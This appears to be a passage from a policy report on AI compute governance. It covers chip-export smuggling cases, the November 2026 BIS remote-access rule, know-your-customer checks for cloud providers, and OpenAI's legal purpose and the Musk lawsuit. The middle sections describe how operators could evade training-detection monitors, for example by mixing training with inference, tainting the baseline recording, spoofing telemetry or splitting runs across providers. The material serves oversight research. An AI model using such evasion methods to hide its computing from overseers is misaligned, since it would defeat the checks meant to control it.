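| Hao Global | Buying for users in the US and Thailand | Intercepted shipment; payments from China; a tip and an undercover agent | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
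| Company-1 | Buying servers for its own use | Messages; camera recordings | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer | Computer company selling to Malaysia and Singapore | Order, packing list and email; bank records | Charges against its owner |

Only Janford's name conflicted with the chip trade, so comparing names with purchases would have flagged one buyer in four. Registers of beneficial owners would not have exposed the three American companies. The Justice Department names Ho and Li as Janford's owners, Hsu owned Hao Global, and Lui owned Earthmade. All three companies could have declared their owners truthfully and still concealed the customer, as they allegedly did.

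Payment and shipping records are the closest thing to a routine check on whether a chip buyer is what it claims to be. Banks and carriers already hold these records, and a seller can ask a new buyer where its money comes from. Tips are less predictable. Grunewald said that the person who reported the New Jersey warehouse did so "out of the goodness of their heart", and pointed to a bill in Congress that would improve the incentives for reporting violations. Rewards would probably bring in more insiders, but also some people who had a grudge or had misunderstood an honest shipment. Investigators would still need the goods or the bank records to confirm a tip.

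### The licence rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within those countries, and BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

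Officials will judge applications for the five countries case by case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. They will consider whether a sale conflicts with American security or foreign policy, and how well the country enforces its own export controls. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent company there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

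Under the rule, an official must approve a shipment even when the buyer has provided an end-user statement. Previously, an exporter who believed that a Thai customer was genuine could ship without asking anyone. Now BIS, which has no sales target to meet, can question the customer's identity, premises and plans before the chips leave the seller. This would have been most useful with a buyer like Company-1 (Thai, according to Tom's Hardware), which openly placed large, repeated orders.

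It would have done less about Hao Global's first purchase, because Lenovo was selling to an American company that claimed an American end user, and a domestic sale needs no export licence. Someone who misdescribes chips on the shipping papers won't apply for a licence either. The exemption for American-owned buyers also depends on accurate information about who owns them, so a front that could pass as the subsidiary of an American company would avoid the licence requirement.

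The rule also regulates remote rental of chips in foreign data centres. Exporters must keep records of the checks that these data centres make on their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's failure to supply enough information is itself a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead. An incomplete answer can now stop the sale, so a data centre loses the usual advantage of saying little.

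Honest buyers will bear much of the burden. A hospital group in Brazil or a university in Singapore that wants a few servers may now have to wait for a decision in Washington. How quickly BIS can decide will depend on staffing, and The Wire China reported earlier in 2026 that employees had been leaving the bureau steadily since the start of 2025. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Why prosecutions cannot show the rate of evasion

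EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. Five cases would imply about ten schemes in total if investigators discover half of them, and about a hundred if they discover one in twenty. The cases are consistent with either rate, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better detection.

The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators found the New Jersey warehouse because somebody told them about it, and they might never have found a scheme whose members all kept quiet. Heim asked of the scheme, "how many more like them are there?" Even in that case, the charges did not cover everyone involved. The Wire China found that two loads of Nvidia chips at the warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, not Hsu.

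Adding up the dollar values would not help much in estimating how much was diverted. The $160 million in the Hao Global case includes attempted exports, while the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of everything Company-1 bought. A Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 is more specific, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. That 57% covers only one group's servers, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all exports that were diverted.

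BIS could estimate the rate of diversion from its end-use checks only if it chose the buyers at random. If officers mainly visit buyers they suspect, they will find missing chips more often than they would among all buyers. Suppose BIS checked 200 deliveries chosen at random and found chips missing from ten. It could estimate that 5% of deliveries had been diverted, with a margin of error from about 3% to 9%. But if inspectors only counted boxes, and replicas fooled them in half the cases where chips were missing, the true figure would be nearer 10%.

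## What large users of computing power declare and what can be checked

A company can train a model on AI chips rented by the hour from a cloud provider. The provider keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has reached China. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring American providers to establish who their largest customers were and what they wanted the computing power for. No American law required this at the time.

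### Banking rules for cloud companies

The proposal was based on the know-your-customer checks used in banking. Before renting out a very large amount of computing power, a provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, its constitution, and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. The provider would check these against government registers and record in general terms what the customer planned to do.

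The provider would then watch for use that did not fit the plan. A customer might buy far more compute than its project needed, or claim to be running a finished model for its users while the activity on its chips looked like training a new one. (Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until it gives better answers. Running the model, called inference, does not change them.) This would be an activities test carried out by a supplier, much as banks once compared a loan with a company's registered objects. The provider would also report some customers to the government, including any with unclear sources of funding. Hao Global, the Texas shell company that bought chips with money wired from China, might have been reported for this reason.

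The checks would apply only above a threshold measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers would have reached it. Providers would issue warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. They could do this without opening anyone's files, since they already count chip-hours for billing.

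Verifying the stated purpose would be harder, as Egan and Heim acknowledged. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the company to see a customer's data.

Know-your-customer rules also need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, both reports and customers' efforts to avoid being reported rose sharply.

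### American rules up to December 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was meant to stop hackers abroad from using American servers, and it also contained provisions on training large AI models. BIS said that other industries already had similar requirements. In March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, and no final rule seems to have followed.

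A separate executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP to the federal government from October 2023 until January 2025, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The House of Representatives voted by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The think tank IAPS complained in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly. The act was still a bill in mid-November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026).

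By then, BIS had found another way to regulate rentals, through its existing power over the chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes BIS's May 2025 warning to suppliers that a cloud company training models for Chinese customers was a red flag. The interim rule of 16 November 2026, part of which the last section covered, went further. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

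The rule anticipates two ways round it:

- Linked data centres count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that this includes sites that share resources or balance workloads between them.
- Training a model on behalf of a company in a restricted country also counts, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

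The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Whether a supplier needs a licence can therefore depend on the customer's stated purpose. A Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 chips for recommendations would have a reason to keep stating that purpose if it started training something else.

By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips, to the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. All these measures aim at foreign customers, and none would make an American developer tell its American cloud provider what it was training.

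### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows which chips a customer has rented, how many, for how long and how they are connected. It also knows who pays, how much electricity the chips draw and how much data goes in and out, even if encryption hides the content. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' maximum speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations. The way the chips are connected is a clue to the customer's purpose, since developers prefer to train models on one large, tightly linked cluster.

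*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) left open whether providers could use such records to classify work reliably without invading customers' privacy. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments on this question, using the physical differences between training and inference. In each step of training, the model produces an output, then the software works out how to improve it and changes the model's numbers. Inference involves only producing the output. Training therefore tends to leave a repeating pattern in the electricity a chip uses.

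Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They used data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work.

They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier, which produced 20 families of disguise. The classifier was still more than 90% accurate on 15 of the 20 when it had not seen that family before. On the hardest work, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

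Even at the classifier's rates for undisguised work, most of the customers it flagged would be honest, as in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants. If ten of 1,000 customers who claimed only to run models were secretly training them, and the rates held for whole accounts, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 honest customers. If the ten used a disguise that it spotted only 43% of the time, it would catch about four.

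The readings also come from software. A cloud customer usually cannot change what the provider's machines report, but a company with its own data centre could send false readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

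Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier trained on three of them caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth mixed brief and limited training with inference. It caught that disguise between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for a characteristic dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be a serious drawback for a developer in a hurry.

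Both experiments taught a classifier what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded an operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. Of the experiments, this is the closest to checking an organisation's activities against its registered purpose. The method needs no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier does not have to guess how somebody might disguise it. Kimpson hid short bursts of training among declared inference on an H200, and the monitor detected all 188 scored bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

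The method depends on an honest reference recording at the start. When Kimpson left an idle chip out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. An operator could cause a worse failure by secretly training a model during the recording, because training would then count as normal and raise no alarm later. In one test, adding only 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level hid one type of training completely.

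These are strong results for single chips, but Kimpson used one small model, and his imaginary operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector. A real operator with thousands of chips and months to practise might do better. But it would have to keep up the disguise throughout a long run, and one mistake could prompt an inspection.

### Ten accounts of 3,200 chips

A customer can also avoid attention by renting from several providers. The calculation below shows how much of a 10^26 FLOP run each provider would see, 10^26 FLOP being the threshold New York law uses to define frontier developers.

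Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run makes use of 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. One chip therefore performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 32,000 chips. If the customer splits the run equally among ten providers, each sees an account that uses about 3,200 chips and a tenth of the threshold. This would not trigger Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80%.

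The number of chips changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chips needed | Chips at each of ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32,200 | 3,200 |
| 30% utilisation | 42,900 | 4,300 |
| 180 days | 16,100 | 1,600 |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | 12,900 | 1,300 |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast, 50% utilisation, 180 days | 5,100 | 510 |

A rule based on the number of chips would therefore go out of date quickly, since a customer with newer chips and more time could do the same work with a sixth as many. Counting operations avoids this problem, but the count has to continue over months and across accounts. It can also flag customers who have trained nothing above the threshold, because developers run many trials. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

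A customer could split a computing run to stay below a reporting threshold, much as people split bank transactions, which banks call structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that one provider can easily spot a run divided among its own data centres, but that several providers would have to combine their records to spot one divided among them. It suggests that a well-chosen threshold could force an evader to use more than ten providers. For example, if providers had to report every customer that reached 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP split equally among ten accounts would still be reported.

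Beneficial ownership matters because the ten accounts may be in the names of ten companies. If all ten name the same owner and the providers can compare records, somebody can add up the total. American competition law may restrict such comparisons between rivals. Egan and Heim propose private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They also cite official statements that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break competition law.

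A search by owner would fail if companies named nominees as their owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement to report beneficial owners, due to begin in January 2024, would reduce the use of shell companies. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers could still look for a shared bank account, office or network address. A shared mailbox, for example, linked 76 American charities.

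If the run were split across ten accounts, each account's purchase would still be large. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs about $139 million, or about $14 million per account. According to Egan and Heim, customers usually have to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team, so staff at each provider could ask what the chips are for and where the money comes from.

The limit in the November 2026 export rule is much lower than 10^26 operations. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform that many. A Chinese customer that wanted to finish in 90 days would have to divide the work among at least 43 data centres to stay below the limit at each, and BIS might treat the data centres as linked because they were working on the same model. Newer chips would not help, because the limit applies to processing power rather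 than the number of chips. An American customer could rent all 32,000 chips without coming under the rule.

### Companies with their own data centres

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to question it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records about their own use, but an outsider would need a way to check them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
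|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips a company bought | Purchases through other companies; where the chips are now |
| Electricity data | Roughly how much computing a site can do | What the computing is for |
| Satellite images | Whether there are large sites missing from a declaration | What equipment is inside |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are present and working | Sites that nobody has declared |
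| Whistleblowers | What managers ordered and why | Whatever the witness did not see |

Chip sales are a good starting point for checks, since few companies make the most advanced chips. But sellers know only the first buyer, and smuggled chips disappear from their records. The Chip Security Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor stocks. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. Eastland reports that Nvidia now says it will require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track chips' locations for government audits.

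Electricity use helps to show whether the declared chips are the ones in use. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 32,000 chips in the example need about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, and an official could then compare the two. A centre that had imported 10,000 chips of this kind should draw about 14 megawatts when they are all working. It might have undeclared chips or many ordinary computers if it drew 45 megawatts, while a draw of only two might mean that the chips were uninstalled or in another country.

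*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a record of power use. Small errors matter at this scale, because five per cent of the power in the example would run about 1,600 chips, enough for 5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 AI chips, to report every year. Centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators report each centre's owner, operator, location, floor area, energy and water use, reused waste heat and volume of data traffic. They do not have to say what their computers are calculating, because the EU set up the scheme to measure efficiency. The EU publishes the results in aggregate. Measuring how many operators comply would require a separate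 count of every centre above 500 kilowatts, which grid connections and planning records could supply.

Satellite images can also reveal a large building with rows of cooling equipment and its own substation, whether or not the owner has declared it. They are much less useful for finding a few hundred chips in an ordinary office block, and they do not show what any chip is doing.

A meter on the main power supply might show whether a data centre is training AI. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that arises when thousands of chips alternately calculate and exchange results, about once a second. With only two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute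 periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small trials, an operator using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

All the power data in that study came from a simulation. Real buildings contain batteries, cooling plant and other customers' machines, and any equipment whose power use varies in a similar pattern would set off the detector. The result justifies a trial at a working data centre, but it is not strong enough to support an accusation against anybody.

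An inspector inside the building can examine the chips themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of their work and that an inspector later examine a random sample of the chips. If 32,000 of a company's 100,000 chips held snapshots from a forbidden run, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The paper also proves that a company cannot improve its chances of avoiding detection by spreading the run over more chips for less time each. If twice as many chips each work half as long, each is less likely to hold a snapshot of the run, but the inspector is more likely to pick a chip that took part.

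The proof assumes that the inspector can sample every chip involved. Chips at an undeclared site would never be in the sample, the problem nuclear inspectors had in Iraq before 1991. The inspector would also have to switch the machines on, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that replicas passed a physical count.

Finding an undeclared site or learning what a project is for may require information from someone who works on it. Egan and Heim suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations. Kimpson and colleagues point out that whistleblowing and interviews depend on trusting the operator's staff, whereas power meters do not. But a meter cannot record what a manager said in a meeting, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together, as they were at Kalaye Electric.

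### Work that falls outside the checks

Some dangerous work needs far fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further for a particular task. On the assumptions used above, a fine-tuning run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 290 chips for one day and cost around $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Such an order would attract no attention, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many universities and small businesses. Egan and Heim accept this limit. They note that some smaller, specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they would leave those models to other safeguards.

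Spreading training over many small sites also makes it harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that evaders appear to have the advantage over anyone trying to detect it from internet traffic, though more research is needed.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that developers are getting more out of models by using more compute when they run them, and that the two kinds of work may come to look more alike. Some training methods already consist largely of running a model many times and learning from its answers. A customer could truthfully declare inference while doing work that the threshold was meant to catch, or declare training while doing nothing unusual.

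Even perfect classification would not reveal what a model was for. Two companies might rent the same number of chips to train models of the same size on biological data, one to design vaccines and the other to design toxins. Their bills and power records could be identical. Inspectors of Soviet laboratories had the same trouble with dual-use equipment. Telling the companies apart would require seeing the data, testing the finished model or talking to the staff, and a cloud provider normally has no right to do the first two.

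If a customer says it is training a model for medical research, a provider can check that it is training a model and roughly how much computing power it is using. The provider has to take the medical purpose largely on trust, unless something else about the customer, such as its owners or funding, does not fit that purpose.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud companies objected to the January 2024 proposal. The industry group i2Coalition argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models. This would protect customers' secrets and save providers a difficult investigation. But a certification adds little if the customer is willing to lie, as Lenovo found when Hao Global named a false end user. A reasonable compromise would let providers rely on a certification until their own records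 contradicted it.

The technology think tank ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers, but said in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, other critics warned about administrative costs and said that honest developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks.

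The objection about cost is stronger against a rule for every foreign account than against Egan and Heim's scheme, which would cover only a handful of very large ones. An organisation spending $50 million on a training run can afford to declare its owners. But such duties can grow, as they have in banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

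Egan and Heim also worried that customers would leave, and wanted other countries to adopt similar checks. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by covering American chips in foreign data centres. It also gives Chinese developers, and anyone else who values secrecy, another reason to use chips made elsewhere.

Monitoring power could expose a developer's secrets, because detailed electrical measurements can reveal much more about how a model works than a count of chip-hours does. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and internal numbers, and to reconstruct text that users had typed. A developer could reasonably refuse to let a government, or a rival working as the government's contractor, take such measurements on its machines.

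Taking readings less often should reveal less about a model, and may still give an inspector enough information. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with only one in every 256 of their readings, and the simulated building meter needed just two a second. Neither experiment tested how much an attacker could still learn from the less frequent readings. An inspector could also leave the recordings on the premises and take away only the result.

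Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would still need physical access to the hardware, and probably a continuous presence on site, to look after the probes. That might be affordable at a few dozen of the largest data centres. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these contained AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

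## OpenAI's legal purpose and who enforces it

A cloud provider usually has to take a customer's word for what a model is for. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has instead written a purpose for all its work into its constitution, and officials in two American states can go to court if its directors ignore that purpose. OpenAI is open about its directors and its business, so it is not a front organisation. Its case raises the question of whether anybody can hold a very large company to the purpose it registered as a small charity.

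### Changes of wording

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit's main governing document. The certificate stated that OpenAI's specific purpose was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also stated that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it (let anyone use and modify it) "when applicable", and that the corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain. It irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to these purposes.

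OpenAI used different words when it applied to the IRS for tax exemption in 2016. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it said its goal was to develop AI in whatever way would do people the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI repeated this goal on its California registration form in August 2017 and added that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Its president signed the form under penalty of perjury. Going by the dates on the form, OpenAI registered more than 18 months late.

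A charity's annual tax return also includes a description of its mission. Simon Willison compared OpenAI's returns year by year and found that OpenAI dropped the passage about openness in 2018. The returns for 2022 and 2023, quoted by Bizz Buzz, described the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", and still included the wording about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, the mission was only to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

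Fortune (2026) reported concern that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its tax return, but this did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring before it took place, had already quoted the same short wording from OpenAI's certificate. OpenAI had therefore replaced its original purpose, which mentioned neither AGI nor humanity, at some point after 2015. The loss of the phrases about openness and financial return probably matters more for verification, because outsiders could compare those phrases with what OpenAI published and how it raised money.

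| Document | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation | AGI should benefit all of humanity | The nonprofit's directors |
| Annual tax returns | A description of the mission | Nobody as to future policy, though lying on a return can be an offence |
| OpenAI Charter | The same mission, with principles on safety, cooperation and sharing benefits | The company has undertaken to follow the principles, but they are not in its certificate |
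| Company's certificate of incorporation | The same mission, with a special rule for safety decisions | The for-profit company and its directors |
| Memorandum with California's attorney general | Commitments on control, safety and reporting | The nonprofit, until both sides agree in writing to end it |

### The restructuring of 2025

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. OpenAI capped the returns of investors and employees, but they would receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July and $10 billion more in January 2023.

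In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its for-profit company run the business on its own while the nonprofit did charitable work in health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) presented the new plan as a continuation of its mission that would also give the nonprofit more money.

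Delaware's registrar accepted the certificate of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit, which its directors must balance against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company's common equity, valued at $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign Not For Private Gain objected in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this reward could make the Foundation favour speed over caution.

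The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs its written consent to change the mission. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further safety commitments that the attorneys general obtained. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

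On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against profit. The two boards also overlap heavily. At first, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A counterexample is the nonprofit board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left, which supports Weissman's larger point that legal control may not be enough.

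### What officials can check

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and her office describes the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect its purpose, for example by keeping company directors who undermine that purpose.

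Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits required information does not count as filed. His office may hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense, and any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

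Few charities have such frequent contact with a regulator, but nearly all the information comes from OpenAI. The memorandum gives no right to inspect OpenAI's computers or test its models, and the experts' paid work covers the listed transactions, not the safety of a new product. The attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. He reserved his rights, so a false statement could reopen the matter, much as false tax returns gave prosecutors a case against Care International's officers.

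Without the Foundation and these agreements, outsiders would be much less able to check or enforce OpenAI's purpose. Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but not to publish the report. Only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The Foundation's stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so 2% would have cost about $10 billion. The few investors who could afford this would have little reason to complain that the directors put too much weight on profit. A charity, by contrast, files a public return with the IRS every year, and an attorney general can sue it without being a shareholder. OpenAI has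 promised California that the company will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. He mainly claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holders may use only for a particular public purpose, and that the defendants had broken its terms by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making business.

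The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, first had to decide whether a donor could bring such a claim. Until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The state's supreme court then allowed other people with a special interest to sue, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a donor won the right to sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a gift for a professorship in surgery. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), the judge relied on these cases to let Musk's claim go ahead.

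When she refused to block the restructuring in 2025, she had been less sure that a trust existed and called the question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

Her 2026 order cites evidence of a dispute among the founders in September 2017 about how to pay for their research. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman, who had given similar assurances, wrote in his private notes that he wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

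Other documents helped OpenAI. Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

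Brockman's notes are strong evidence that the founders were not fully candid with Musk, but weaker evidence that the later structure betrayed OpenAI's purpose, because someone can mislead a donor about a plan that would still serve the public. In court, OpenAI's lawyers said there had been no binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI needed billions of dollars that donations could not supply (International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026)).

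By the trial in April 2026, Musk had narrowed his 26 claims to two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, OpenAI's nonprofit status restored, and Altman and Brockman removed. Daniel Schrager of the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, reported that Musk's damages expert had been explaining the $134 billion for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had reached a verdict.

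On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. In the jury's view, any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts those dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The judge accepted the verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). Jurors were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if the claims were too late, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

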